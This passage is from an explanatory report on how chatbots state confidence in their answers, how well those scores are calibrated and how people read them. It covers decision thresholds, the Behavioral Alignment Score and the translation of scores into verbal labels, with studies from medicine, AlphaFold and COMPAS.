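| Difficult trivia | 17 | ChatGPT 16, Gemini 30, Claude Sonnet 7, Claude Haiku 9 | 0.50 | 0.57, 0.62, 0.65, 0.48 |
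| Facts about an unnamed university | 14 | ChatGPT 22, Gemini 12, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 12 | 0.52 | 0.54, 0.58, 0.52, 0.54 |

Neither people nor chatbots were consistently better at judging their own accuracy. Gemini's figure of 67 comes from the sketch game, where it got about one of 20 drawings right but estimated that it had got 14. On the trivia questions, people's confidence ratings for single answers were no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, while Claude Sonnet's had an AUROC of 0.65, where 0.5 is chance.

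People differed from each other much more than repeated runs of the same chatbot did. In the football study, people on average expected to get 59% right and got 61%, but individual estimates were often far off, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, compared with 2 for ChatGPT. Some of that spread must reflect differences in knowledge and optimism as well as in how people use a scale. Experience with one chatbot's scores should therefore help someone interpret its next answer to a similar question, while experience with one pharmacist is little help in interpreting the confidence of another.

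Cash and colleagues also tested whether doing a task improved confidence judgements. In the sketch game, people's average error fell from 3.0 drawings when they predicted their score to 2.4 when they estimated it afterwards. ChatGPT's error rose from 1.5 to 3.7. The researchers suggest that people may have a unique ability to learn about their own performance, perhaps because of cues from memory. That doesn't fit well with their later trivia study, in which people's estimates did not improve after the quiz but those of both Claude models did, with Sonnet's error falling from 2.2 questions to 1.4.

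People and ChatGPT reported high confidence on many of the same sketches, with a correlation of 0.88 across the words to be guessed. On the trivia questions, the correlation was only 0.17 and not statistically significant. A user therefore can't safely assume that the chatbot will report high confidence, or answer correctly, when a question feels easy. The newest chatbot in these studies was Claude Sonnet 3.7, so the sizes of the errors are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026.

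### How people read confidence into machines

Users can form an impression of how sure a chatbot is even if it shows no confidence indicator. Colombatto and Fleming studied this in seven preregistered experiments, each with 52 to 113 participants after exclusions. In most of them, participants watched another agent make a series of choices and rated how confident it seemed on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers described the agent as either a person or an AI system, but generated the behaviour of both in the same way.

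| What the observers watched | Confidence credited to AI | Confidence credited to a person | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a faint pattern, with human-like timing | 54.2 | 45.7 | 8.5 |
| The same task, with fast and regular timing | 64.2 | 52.1 | 12.1 |
| The same fast timing, with no picture of the agent | 56.8 | 48.0 | 8.8 |
| Choosing the country with the larger or smaller population | 63.2 | 59.1 | 4.0 |
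| Naming the emotion on a face | 69.9 | 70.3 | −0.4 |

In the first four of these experiments, observers credited the AI with more confidence for the same behaviour. The gap was largest early on and shrank as they watched more choices, but it didn't disappear. They also rated the AI as more competent and more trustworthy.

In the first experiment, observers also responded to the agent's behaviour, giving higher ratings when it was right (55, against 45 when it was wrong) and when it answered quickly. Speed affected their ratings of the robot more than their ratings of the person. People read a machine's pauses as hesitation, though it may not hesitate in the human sense. This could mislead chatbot users, because a slow reply may only mean that the server is busy.

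For emotions, the overall difference was close to zero and not statistically significant, but the order of viewing mattered. Participants who watched the AI first rated people as more confident (73.2 to 68.9), while those who watched a person first rated the AI as more confident (71.0 to 67.4). Several participants said afterwards that some of the human choices had surprised them. Colombatto and Fleming suggest that seeing people make odd choices raised participants' opinions of the AI they watched next.

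Colombatto and Fleming's final experiment tested whether beliefs about accuracy cause the effect. Participants first watched two algorithms make choices and received feedback showing that one was right 54% of the time and the other 79%. Both algorithms were then right 65% of the time, but participants no longer received feedback. They still rated the previously better algorithm as more confident (58.9 versus 55.1). Prior beliefs therefore affect how confident a machine seems. But a 25-point difference in accuracy changed the ratings by only about 4 points, and the experiment included no human agent, so it doesn't show that such beliefs explain the whole gap between AI and people. Colombatto and Fleming think a general tendency to see AI as confident probably contributes as well.

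In the advice experiment, 52 participants made their own choice about an image, then saw the choice of another person or an algorithm and could change their answer. The advice contradicted their choice on 36% of trials, and they switched on 30% of those. Colombatto and Fleming report that participants switched more often when the advice came from the algorithm, with roughly four times the odds (a coefficient of 1.37 in a logistic model).

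The size of that effect is unclear. The fitted averages are 1.87 for the algorithm and 0.45 for the person. If these are log-odds of switching, people switched 87% and 61% of the time respectively, far above the overall rate of 30%. The averages would fit that overall rate better if they described keeping the first answer, but that would reverse the finding, so the finding needs checking against the public raw data. The reported correlation of 0.50 between trusting an adviser and taking its advice, however, supports the stated direction. The experiment also can't show that perceived confidence made participants switch, because they never rated the advisers' confidence.

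People may give less weight to a probability stated by an AI than to one stated by an expert. In *How can AI probabilities be informative?* (Nakamura and Kimura, 2026), 222 university students evaluated 23 numerical and verbal phrases about the chance that a share price would rise. The phrases came from either an AI or an expert. Students found extreme probabilities more informative than moderate ones from both sources.

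Nakamura and Kimura explain this with Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far a stated probability p is from the probability q that the listener already had in mind:

KL = p × log₂(p / q) + (1 − p) × log₂((1 − p) / (1 − q))

If a student already thinks a rise has a 50% chance, a forecast of 50% has a divergence of zero, while forecasts of 10% and 90% each have a divergence of 0.53 bits. The researchers fitted their model to the ratings and found that, when the forecast came from an AI, students seemed to start from a lower probability of a rise and give the divergence less weight.

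These differences can have opposite effects. For a student who starts from 40% instead of 50%, a 90% forecast provides 0.79 bits of information instead of 0.53, so the lower starting point alone would make a confident forecast of a rise more informative. The weaker weighting makes it less informative. Colombatto and Fleming's observers had no stated probability to discount, and they were watching tasks that people may expect machines to do well. Students may have had less faith that an AI could predict share prices.

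## How the costs of error set the score at which to act

Even when a score of 85% is well calibrated, whether the parent should give the medicine also depends on how much harm a wrong dose would do, how much the right dose would help, and how much trouble it is to call the pharmacist.

### The decision threshold

Take the case with only two actions, following the advice and rejecting it. Following wrong advice costs L, and rejecting right advice forgoes a benefit G. The other two outcomes count as zero because the parent couldn't have done better. If the advice has a probability p of being right, the average losses are:

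follow: (1 − p) × L

reject: p × G

Following is better when (1 − p) × L is smaller than p × G, which is the same as:

p > L / (L + G)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. L and G can be in any unit, such as money or points on a scale of harm, because multiplying both by the same number leaves the threshold unchanged. If a wrong dose does as much harm as a right dose does good, the threshold is 50%.

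Relieving the child's fever might be worth 20 points. If the medicine has little margin between a helpful dose and a dangerous one, the harm from a wrong dose might be 100 points, so the threshold is 100 / 120, or 83%. If a wrong dose would do little harm, the figure might be 10 points, so the threshold is 10 / 30, or 33%. A score of 85% is above both thresholds, but only just above the first.

*Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* traces this reasoning in medicine to 1975 and credits Pauker and Kassirer with the "therapeutic threshold", the probability of disease at which a clinician is indifferent between treating and not treating. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria with cancer. Doctors may treat malaria even when it isn't very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be almost certain of cancer before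 starting chemotherapy. In the formula, malaria has a large G and chemotherapy has a large L.

### Checking as a third action

The parent can also call the pharmacist. Assume that the call costs k and always reveals whether the dose is right, so the parent then makes the correct choice and loses only k. Calling is better than rejecting the advice when k is less than p × G, and better than following it when k is less than (1 − p) × L. Checking is therefore the best action when:

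k / G < p < 1 − k / L

With G = 20 and a loss of 5 points for a call, the lower boundary is 5 / 20, or 25%. The upper boundary depends on the harm a wrong dose would do.

| Cost of a wrong dose (L) | Check between | Average loss at 85%: reject | Check | Follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25% and 95% | 17 | 5 | 15 |
| 10 | 25% and 50% | 17 | 5 | 1.5 |

When an answer scores 85%, the parent should check it if it is about the dangerous medicine and follow it if it is about the mild one. Following the answer about the dangerous medicine without a call triples the average loss, even though 85% is above the two-action threshold of 83%.

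Checking is never the best action if k / G is larger than 1 − k / L. With L = 10, this happens once the call costs more than about 6.7 points, and the parent should then go back to the simple threshold of 33%. If the call costs only 1 point, as it might when the pharmacy is open, the parent should check any answer scored between 5% and 90%, including the 85% answer about the mild medicine.

Pauker and Kassirer extended their model in much the same way. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes the 1980 version, in which a doctor does nothing below one probability, treats above a higher one and investigates in between. This is the best case for the labels low, medium and high, because each could stand for an action, but the two medicines need different cut-points. If a designer sets the cut-points at 25% and 95% to suit the dangerous medicine, an 85% answer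 about the mild one is labelled "medium", and the parent makes a needless call. If the designer sets them at 25% and 50% to suit the mild medicine, an 85% answer about the dangerous one is labelled "high", and the parent might not call.

A high score can also stop checks that would have prevented mistakes. With L = 100, a parent who is 60% sure of the dose from memory should call the pharmacist, who will always give the right dose. If the chatbot confirms the remembered dose with a score of 96%, the parent should skip the call. Skipping it saves 5 points and adds an average loss of 4 from wrong doses, so the parent is 1 point better off on average, but the child's chance of getting a wrong dose rises from zero to 4%.

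*Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) analyses this effect by judging advice only on the final decision, without counting what the user spends on information. By that measure, the paper finds that AI advice can do harm when there are three possible states of the world, but not when there are two. The parent's case has only two states, a right dose and a wrong one, yet the advice still does harm. The results differ because the paper ties the cost of information to how much uncertainty it removes, whereas a phone call costs the same however sure the parent already is.

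### When the assumptions fail

These boundaries assume a calibrated score. Suppose the chatbot is right only 80% of the time when it shows 97%. With L = 100, the parent would follow the advice at an average loss of 20, although calling would have meant a loss of 5. With L = 10, the same overconfidence doesn't change the decision, because 80% and 97% are both above the upper boundary of 50%. Miscalibration leads to a worse decision only when it moves the score across a boundary.

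*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) measured the cost of using such a threshold in software that either acts automatically or sends a case to a person for review. A review counted as 1 and a wrong action as 10, so the software should act when its confidence is above 1 − 1/10, or 90%. With one model, Jev, this threshold cost 0.248 per case, close to the 0.234 for a threshold fitted to part of the data. With another, a multilingual version of Laya, it cost 0.99, almost as much as sending every case for review, which would cost 1. Temperature scaling reduced Laya's cost to 0.79.

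Correcting the scores is harder when errors are very costly. At a cost ratio of 100 to 1, the threshold for acting is 99%, and temperature scaling raised the cost for an English version of Laya from 0.83 to 1.01. A single temperature can improve the scores on average but leave the highest ones inaccurate.

The user also has to know the costs, and even specialists find them hard to set. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports no consensus on how to determine the therapeutic threshold, which varies with the patient's condition and how much weight doctors and patients give each risk. But users often need only a rough idea of the costs. At a score of 85%, calling is better than following the advice if a wrong dose costs more than k / 0.15, or about seven times as much as the call. A parent can probably judge whether a wrong dose would be seven times as bad as a phone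 call without putting a number on either.

Some costs of following advice don't depend on whether the advice is right. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) considers a worker who disagrees with an AI system and must choose one of the two answers. If nobody is watching, she should switch whenever the system is more likely to be right than she is. But if observers think less of her for relying on AI, and this matters as much to her as 10 percentage points of accuracy, she will keep an answer she is 80% sure of even if the system's answer has an 85% chance of being right.

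Nor do real checks always reveal the truth. For an unreliable check, *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* sets out Pauker and Kassirer's approach, which takes account of how often a test misses a disease and how often it gives a false alarm. For the parent, if the pharmacist judges both right and wrong doses correctly with probability r, the average loss from calling and doing as she says is:

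k + (1 − r) × [p × G + (1 − p) × L]

If the pharmacist is right 90% of the time, the range for calling about the dangerous medicine shrinks from 25–95% to about 54–92%. For the mild one, it shrinks from 25–50% to about 32–36%. The formula also assumes that the pharmacist is no more likely to be wrong when the chatbot is wrong. Asking the same chatbot again would be a much poorer check, because it may repeat its mistake.

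Comparing average losses suits only someone indifferent to risk. At 96%, following the advice about the dangerous medicine means a 1 in 25 chance of losing 100 points. The average loss is 4, but many parents would rather lose 5 for certain. They can allow for this by raising L. If they count a wrong dose as a loss of 200, the upper boundary moves from 95% to 97.5%, so the call becomes worthwhile at 96%. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues note in *The threshold model revisited* (2018) that the original medical model didn't explicitly include the decision-maker's values and preferences.

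### The Behavioral Alignment Score

Someone evaluating a chatbot rarely knows how much its users lose from a wrong answer. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, therefore grade a model's confidence across the whole range of decision thresholds. For their Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS), they assume a user for every threshold t between 0 and 1. Each user gains 1 from following a right answer, loses t / (1 − t) from following a wrong one, and gets 0 for ignoring the answer. This is the two-action case with G = 1 and L = t / (1 − t), which makes L / (L + G) equal to t. A user with a threshold of 50% loses 1 from following a wrong answer, and one with a threshold of 90% loses 9.

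Every user whose threshold is no higher than the stated confidence s follows the answer. Averaging the results over all thresholds gives a simple formula for each answer:

right answer: s

wrong answer: s + ln(1 − s)

BAS is the mean score over all answers. At 85% confidence, a right answer scores 0.85 and a wrong one scores −1.05. At 99%, a right answer scores only a little more, 0.99, but a wrong one scores −3.62.

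A model gets the highest average score by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is p and the model states s, its average score is s + (1 − p) × ln(1 − s), which is highest when s = p. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% gives an average score of 0.23, while stating 30% gives 0.16 and stating 90% gives −0.02.

BAS rewards discrimination as well as calibration. System A, which scored all 100 of its answers at 80%, gets a BAS of 0.48. System B, which scored its right answers at 99% and its wrong ones at 90%, gets 0.51 despite its poor calibration. If System B scored its wrong answers at 98%, its AUROC would still be 1, but its BAS would fall to 0.21.

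Log loss, an older measure, is −ln(s) for a right answer and −ln(1 − s) for a wrong one, so the penalty is the same for a right answer at 1% as for a wrong answer at 99%. Wu and colleagues illustrate how this differs from BAS with two models that each give one right and one wrong answer. The first model's confidence is 99.9% for both answers, and the second's is 0.1% for both. Both models have a log loss of 3.45, but the first has a BAS of −2.45 and the second a BAS of almost exactly zero. Nearly every user ignores the second model, so it is useless but does no harm.

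This asymmetry comes from the choice of imaginary users. Moon (2026) notes in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that scores that reward honest reporting are mixtures of scores for single thresholds, and each mixture weights users differently. BAS fixes the gain from a right answer (G) at 1 and lets the loss from a wrong one (L) grow without limit. If L and G always added up to 1 instead, the same averaging would give half the squared penalty that Damani and colleagues used to train their model. BAS therefore suits uses where a wrong answer could be ruinous but a missed answer couldn't be. It would be a poor guide in an emergency where ignoring good advice could be fatal.

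Wu and colleagues tested 12 models on short factual questions (SimpleQA), medical exam questions (MedQA) and competition mathematics (AIME), and asked each one for an answer and a confidence score together.

| Questions | Accuracy, % | ECE, points | BAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 9 to 33 | 49 to 84 | −3.86 to −0.48 |
| MedQA | 75 to 92 | 3 to 14 | 0.39 to 0.76 |
| AIME | 5 to 85 | 6 to 85 | −6.52 to 0.57 |

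A model that always stated 0% confidence would have a BAS of zero. All 12 models scored below zero on SimpleQA, so users would have done better to ignore them. More accurate models generally had a higher BAS, but on AIME, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and scored −5.06, while the smallest Mistral model solved 5% and scored −1.68 because it was less often certain of its mistakes.

BAS also differed between models that scored about the same on other measures. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 and the medium-sized Mistral model had nearly the same accuracy and ranking quality, and both had an ECE of 68 to 69 points, but Llama's BAS was −2.97 and Mistral's was −1.26. Llama gave more of its wrong answers confidence scores close to 100%.

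Asking Llama for three candidate answers with probabilities, instead of one answer, raised its BAS on SimpleQA to −0.25. Recalibrating its confidence scores on 1,000 other questions raised the BAS to 0.02. But a model that is right 19% of the time, as Llama was, would also get 0.02 by stating 19% confidence in every answer. Recalibration mainly stopped users from following bad advice and hardly helped them identify the good answers.

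*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) cautions that a single wrong answer given with near-certainty can dominate the BAS. A wrong answer at exactly 100% would make the score minus infinity, so Wu and colleagues capped confidence at 99.99%, which makes −8.2 the lowest possible score for one answer. On a set of 60 problems, like the AIME questions, one such error lowers the average by 0.14. With a cap of 99.9999%, it would lower the average by 0.21. For models that often claim certainty, the size of the BAS therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of cap, and comparisons between models are safer to rely on than the absolute values. The models tested are also older than the flagships of autumn 2026, so the method is likely to stay useful for longer than the rankings.

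### Leaving the costs to the user or building them in

A designer who shows a probability leaves users to weigh the costs of error themselves. The parent with the dangerous medicine and the parent with the mild one can then use the same number. The designer can instead build those costs into the advice.

One way to do this is to tell a language model the costs and let it decide when to answer. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models that a right answer would earn 1 point and a wrong one would lose between 0.1 and 100. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. The models kept answering almost everything. When the researchers instead applied the correct threshold to the models' stated confidence scores, results improved for all ten models on a set of very hard expert questions. GPT-5-mini's average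 rose from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. All ten averages stayed below the zero a model would earn by never answering, because the stated confidence scores were too high.

Moon found that the effect of a change in wording can look like caution. Across 12 versions of small open models with a stated threshold of 75%, adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of abstentions from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstentions, but their share fell by 0.8 percentage points.

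In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 27B did respond to such instructions, abstaining more as the stated threshold rose. Without a stated threshold, it tended to answer when its confidence was above about 39%, as if a wrong answer did only 0.6 times as much harm as a right one did good. A 39% threshold would be far too low for the dangerous medicine.

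Software outside the model can apply the threshold more reliably, but the scores must be calibrated. Moon's external threshold beat the "I abstain" instruction at 50% when the calibration data matched the test questions. When it was calibrated on one set of trivia questions and tested on another, it did worse than the instruction at 75%.

Designers can also train an AI adviser to account for these costs. In *The Value of AI Advice*, Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024) built TeamRules, which learns when to offer advice based on which errors the expert makes, how likely the expert is to accept advice, and how much time a disagreement takes. If a disagreement costs a tenth as much as a wrong decision and the expert accepts half of the advice, contradicting the expert is worthwhile only if following the advice would lower the chance of error by more than 20 percentage points.

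In one simulation with heart disease data, missing the disease counted three times as much as a false alarm, and disagreements carried no penalty. The simulated expert was 60% accurate with younger patients who had the disease and 95% accurate with everyone else. The researchers compared TeamRules with an adviser that used the same 3-to-1 weighting but did not take the expert into account.

| Change from the expert working alone | TeamRules | Adviser that ignores the expert |
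|---|---|---|
| Reduction in average loss per patient | 0.122 | 0.002 |
| Missed disease corrected in younger patients | 71% | 49% |
| Total number of errors | up 18% | up 41% |

With TeamRules, the expert made more errors but did less harm, because false alarms replaced more harmful misses. TeamRules would have failed an evaluation that counted only accuracy. Both advisers used the costs of error, so the gap between them shows the value of adapting to the expert. The simulation involved no real doctors, and it had no adviser that ignored the costs, so it can't show how much using them helped.

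The decision threshold explains why the extra errors can be worthwhile. If the expert sees no disease and the system predicts it, following wrong advice costs 1 and rejecting right advice forgoes 3, so the expert should follow the advice when it is more than 25% likely to be right. If the expert sees disease and the system doesn't predict it, the costs are reversed and the threshold is 75%. When TeamRules contradicted the expert, it was almost always by predicting disease where the expert saw none. It was right in 35% of all disagreements, so following it was usually the better choice.

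Its confidence scores, however, averaged 87% in those disagreements, because each score was the past accuracy of a rule over all the cases it covered, including the many in which the expert would have agreed. If a clinician considers a false alarm as bad as a miss, perhaps because it would lead to risky surgery, the threshold for acting is 50%. Advice that is right 35% of the time falls below that threshold, but the displayed 87% would lead the clinician to follow it.

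## Turning a score into low, medium and high

A designer who wants to show a label instead of a percentage has to choose how many labels to use, where to put the cut-points between them, and how to word each one.

The simplest choice is to divide the scale into equal bands, which for three labels puts the cut-points at 33% and 67%. But chatbots' stated scores cluster near the top of the scale, so almost every answer would be labelled "high". The designer could instead give each label to a third of the answers. But then, if a third of the scores are above 96% and another third are between 90% and 96%, an answer scored at 89% is labelled "low", even if 89% of such answers are right.

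Designers can also base the cut-points on how people interpret words. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) matches a model's confidence to hedging phrases using a meta-analysis of the numbers people attach to those phrases. Alternatively, designers can put the cut-points at the scores where users should change what they do. For the dangerous medicine, when the user could call a pharmacist, those scores were 25% and 95%.

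The same word can cover different ranges on different scales. A score of 85% is "likely" on NATO's intelligence scale but too high for "likely" on the American one.

More labels preserve more detail. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and users read each of k equal bands as its midpoint. Each band is 100/k points wide, and its scores are on average a quarter of that width from the midpoint, so the average error is 25/k points. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) uses this figure as the smallest error possible with a limited vocabulary. The error is 8.3 points for three labels, 5 for five and 2.5 for ten, but it matters only if it changes what the user does.

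### When a label leads to a worse decision

Suppose "high" means a score of 70% or above, and scores of 75% and 97% are equally common among "high" answers. A parent asks about the dangerous medicine while the pharmacy is closed, so she can't check the answer. The costs are still L = 100 and G = 20, so her decision threshold is 83%.

| What the parent does | Average loss at 75% | Average loss at 97% | Average over both |
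|---|---|---|---|
| Follow both | 25 | 3 | 14 |
| Reject both | 15 | 19.4 | 17.2 |
| Reject at 75%, follow at 97% | 15 | 3 | 9 |

If she sees only the label, she has to treat all "high" answers alike. On average 86% of them are right, so she does best to follow them all and loses 14 points per answer. If she sees the scores, she can reject the first kind and follow the second, which reduces the loss to 9 points per answer, 5 fewer than with the label alone.

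With the mild medicine, L is 10 and the threshold is 33%. She should follow the advice at both scores, so she loses nothing by seeing only the label. The exact score matters when a band contains scores both above and below the user's decision threshold.

The size of the loss depends on how far those scores are from the threshold. If t is the threshold, following an answer instead of rejecting it changes the average loss by:

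(1 − p) × L − p × G = (L + G) × (t − p)

At 75%, this is 120 × 0.083, or 10 points. Half of the "high" answers have this score, which gives the loss of 5. Following an answer scored at 82% would lose only 1.6 points more than rejecting it, so cut-points don't have to be exact. Rounding the cut-point from 83% to 80% would lose this parent at most 4 points on any answer.

Labels also do less harm when checking is easy. If the pharmacy is open and a call adds a loss of only 5 points, a parent who sees only "high" should call every time. A parent who sees the scores should call at 75% and follow the advice at 97%, for an average loss of 4 points. The label now adds 1 point to the average loss, down from 5.

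With the pharmacy closed, three labels with cut-points at 33% and 83% could serve both medicines perfectly. In general, k labels have k − 1 cut-points and can serve k − 1 thresholds without loss. If parents can also call, serving both medicines takes four labels, and the one for 50 to 95% would mean "call" for the dangerous medicine and "follow" for the mild one. As more users with different costs share the chatbot, the designer needs so many labels that a numerical score would work just as well.

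The calculation also assumes that the parent knows how often "high" answers are right. If she guesses 75%, which is below her threshold, she will reject every "high" answer and lose 17.2 points per answer instead of 14.

### The bands in AlphaFold and COMPAS

AlphaFold is Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and AlphaFold gives each of them a confidence score from 0 to 100. According to *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions*, AlphaFold's developers call scores of 90 and above "very high", 70 to 90 "high", 50 to 70 "low" and anything less "very low". There is no medium band, so a score of 69 is "low" and 71 is "high".

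A score of 85 is a prediction of how well the structure around the amino acid would match one measured in a laboratory, not an 85% chance that the amino acid is in the right place. To compute the match, researchers take pairs of atoms that are close together in the measured structure and calculate the share whose predicted distance is within 0.5 ångströms of the measured one (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). They repeat this with tolerances of 1, 2 and 4 ångströms and average the four shares. If the shares are 50%, 70%, 90% and 98%, the match is 77, which is in the "high" band even though half of the distances are off by more than 0.5 ångströms.

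*Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, by AlphaFold's developers, reports that the scores are well calibrated, based on 10,215 protein chains with measured structures. Calibration here means that the predicted match agrees with the actual match. "High" therefore means an expected match of 70 to 90, not the share of amino acids that are right, so it can't be used as p in the threshold formula.

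Choosing a cutoff between bands also means judging which errors matter. A chemist designing a drug to fit a small pocket in a protein may need distances accurate to within half an ångström, while a biologist who wants the rough shape may need only four. A cutoff of 70 is unlikely to suit both. Someone interested in the whole protein needs more than the score. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* explains that separate parts of a protein can be accurate while their positions relative to each other are wrong.

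COMPAS is a commercial tool that some American courts use to assess whether a defendant is likely to reoffend. By most accounts, it ranks defendants against a reference group and scores them from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of the group at each score. Scores of 1 to 4 are "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". "High" therefore means the top 30% of the group, however many of them go on to reoffend. If 10% of the whole group reoffend, at most a third of the "high" band can be reoffenders, even if the ranking is perfect. If 60% reoffend, a perfect ranking would put only reoffenders in the "high" band.

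A judge who detained everyone in the "high" band would be using the cut-point between 7 and 8 as a decision threshold. If a third of those people would reoffend, detaining them all does less harm than releasing them all only if releasing a reoffender does more than twice as much harm as detaining someone needlessly. Whoever labeled the top three tenths "high" may not have considered that ratio, but a court that detains people because of the label alone is implicitly assuming it holds.

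### How people read verbal categories

Many organisations publish a table of the percentages their probability words stand for. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested whether such a table helps people understand the American intelligence scale. Their 924 volunteers, more than half of them Australian, each read eight statements from US intelligence reports, for example that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. For each statement, they gave their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability the writer had in mind.

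One group saw only the words. A second could click a link to the table, a third could hover over the word to see its range, and a fourth saw the range in brackets in the sentence. The researchers divided the overlap between each reader's range and the official one by the total span the two ranges covered together. If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1 to 15% and the official range is 5 to 20%, the ranges share 10 of 19 percentage points, an overlap of 53%.

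| Format | Average overlap | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to the table | 39% | 64% |
| Range on hovering | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The overlap figures understate how accurate readers were. If someone takes "likely" to mean 60 to 75%, their range is entirely inside the official 55 to 80%, but their overlap is only 60%. The best estimates are easier to interpret, and they show the same large advantage for brackets. Even so, 18% of the best estimates from readers who saw brackets were outside the range printed in the sentence.

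Fewer than half of the people who could click or hover did so even once. If a chatbot puts the meaning of "high" behind a symbol or a pop-up, as in one of the mock-ups by Warren and colleagues, many users will probably never see it.

Readers also disagreed more about negative words. Their best estimates had a standard deviation of about 21 points for "unlikely" and 13 for "likely". Wintle and colleagues suggest people get more practice at judging likely events, because they more often notice things that happen than things that don't.

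Reading the definitions beforehand may not help much either. On NATO's scale, "unlikely" means 10 to 40% and "likely" means 60 to 90%. In an experiment, about 1,200 adults in Canada and the United States read a forecast about whether half of a group of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive. Most had just seen the scale with its numbers. When the forecast contained only the word, the median estimates for "likely" and "unlikely" were both close to 50%. Adding the range separated the estimates, and the range without the word worked just as well. About 11% of those who saw only the word answered 50% and gave no range around it, compared with 0.3% of those who saw numbers. The people in that 11% may have been unable to attach a number to the word.

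Wintle's volunteers had no such trouble, and their best estimates for the same two words averaged 73% and 29%. The word "half" in the story about the civilians may have drawn some answers towards 50%, but it can't be the whole explanation. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) used a story about the stock market with no "half" in it, and participants still put "unlikely" at 48% on average. Participants in the civilian and stock market studies came from commercial online panels, whereas Wintle and colleagues recruited people who had asked to hear more about a research project. The panels are probably closer to the public that uses chatbots.

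### Words as recommendations

Collins and Mandel asked whether words and numbers differ in what they convey, as well as in how much detail they give. In the larger of their two experiments, 601 people imagined consulting a financial adviser, who said that a stock was "unlikely" or "likely" to rise substantially, or that it had about a 25% or a 75% chance. The adviser never recommended buying or not buying, but participants rated how clearly the forecast conveyed a recommendation and how clearly it conveyed a probability.

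"Unlikely" conveyed a recommendation more clearly than it conveyed a probability, and "about a 25% chance" did the reverse. Both differences were nearly half a standard deviation. The optimistic forecasts showed the same pattern, but it was much weaker, and for "likely" it was not statistically significant. The evidence that words convey recommendations therefore comes mainly from the pessimistic forecasts. One sentence in the results section reverses the comparison between words and numbers, but the abstract and discussion agree on the direction given here.

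Collins and Mandel's explanation for the difference is that "unlikely to rise" draws attention to the stock not rising, whereas "a 25% chance of rising" mentions the rise and so sounds less like a warning. Participants thought less of an adviser who had said "unlikely" than of one who had said 25% if the stock then rose, and more if it didn't. For the optimistic forecasts, the format made no difference. An earlier, smaller experiment with 258 people, using 20% and 70%, produced the same pattern.

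One phrase can also encourage a choice while another with the same probability discourages it. Wintle and colleagues describe an earlier study in which almost three times as many people endorsed a treatment with "some possibility" of being effective as one whose effectiveness was "quite uncertain", even though a separate group had given both phrases the same numerical probability.

A parent may read "high confidence" under a dose as advice to give it, and "low confidence" as advice not to. That helps her if the designer chose the cut-points for her medicine, but misleads her if they suit a milder one. Collins and Mandel advise experts to give forecasts as numbers and, separately, advice as reasoned arguments. Their adviser was a human who described an event as "likely" or "unlikely", so the effect may be different for a chatbot's confidence in its own answer.

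### How language models use the same words

If the designer lets the model choose the word, the result depends on how the model uses that word as well as how the user reads it. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched human estimates for some probability words but not others. Kejriwal calls the gaps significant in *Probably doesn't mean the same thing to your AI* (2026), an account of the version of the study published in *npj Complexity*.

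Petridis and colleagues asked 19 newer models to give a number for each of 11 expressions, ten times each, and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did and closely matched people's averages for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They generally gave the other expressions higher numbers than people had. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people. People disagree about this word, with some placing it near zero and others near 50%.

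If models also choose their words this way, a patient who reads that side effects are "possible" will tend to underestimate the risk the wording was meant to convey. The evidence that the gap is larger for negative words such as "unlikely" than for positive ones is weak, although the paper's abstract emphasises this bias. The difference averaged 2.1 points, was borderline statistically significant, and was no longer significant when the models had to explain their answers.

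People disagree with each other about what probability words mean more than the average model disagrees with the average person. Wintle's volunteers put "unlikely" at 22% when they read it on its own, while Collins and Mandel's panel put it at 48%. That 26-point difference is nearly twice the gap between models and people for "possible". Anyone training a model to match human readings would therefore have to choose which group of people to match.

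Petridis and colleagues also tested whether models were self-consistent. They gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked in a separate request what number the word stood for. The average gap between the first and last numbers was 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 15 for Claude Haiku 4.5. A model that always answered 50 would be off by 25 points on average, and four of the smaller models did worse. For those models, a verbal label would add far more error than the 8.3 points that come from having only three bands.

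A model could interpret expressions such as "very likely" just as people do and still use them badly. So Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, answer science questions using expressions from a list. They then fitted a value to each expression so that the values predicted as well as possible which answers were right.

| Expression | Fitted value for GPT-4o | Average human reading |
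|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.839 | 0.900 |
| I think | 0.710 | 0.630 |
| Almost certain | 0.677 | 0.920 |
| Very likely | 0.355 | 0.853 |
| Likely | 0.000 | 0.655 |

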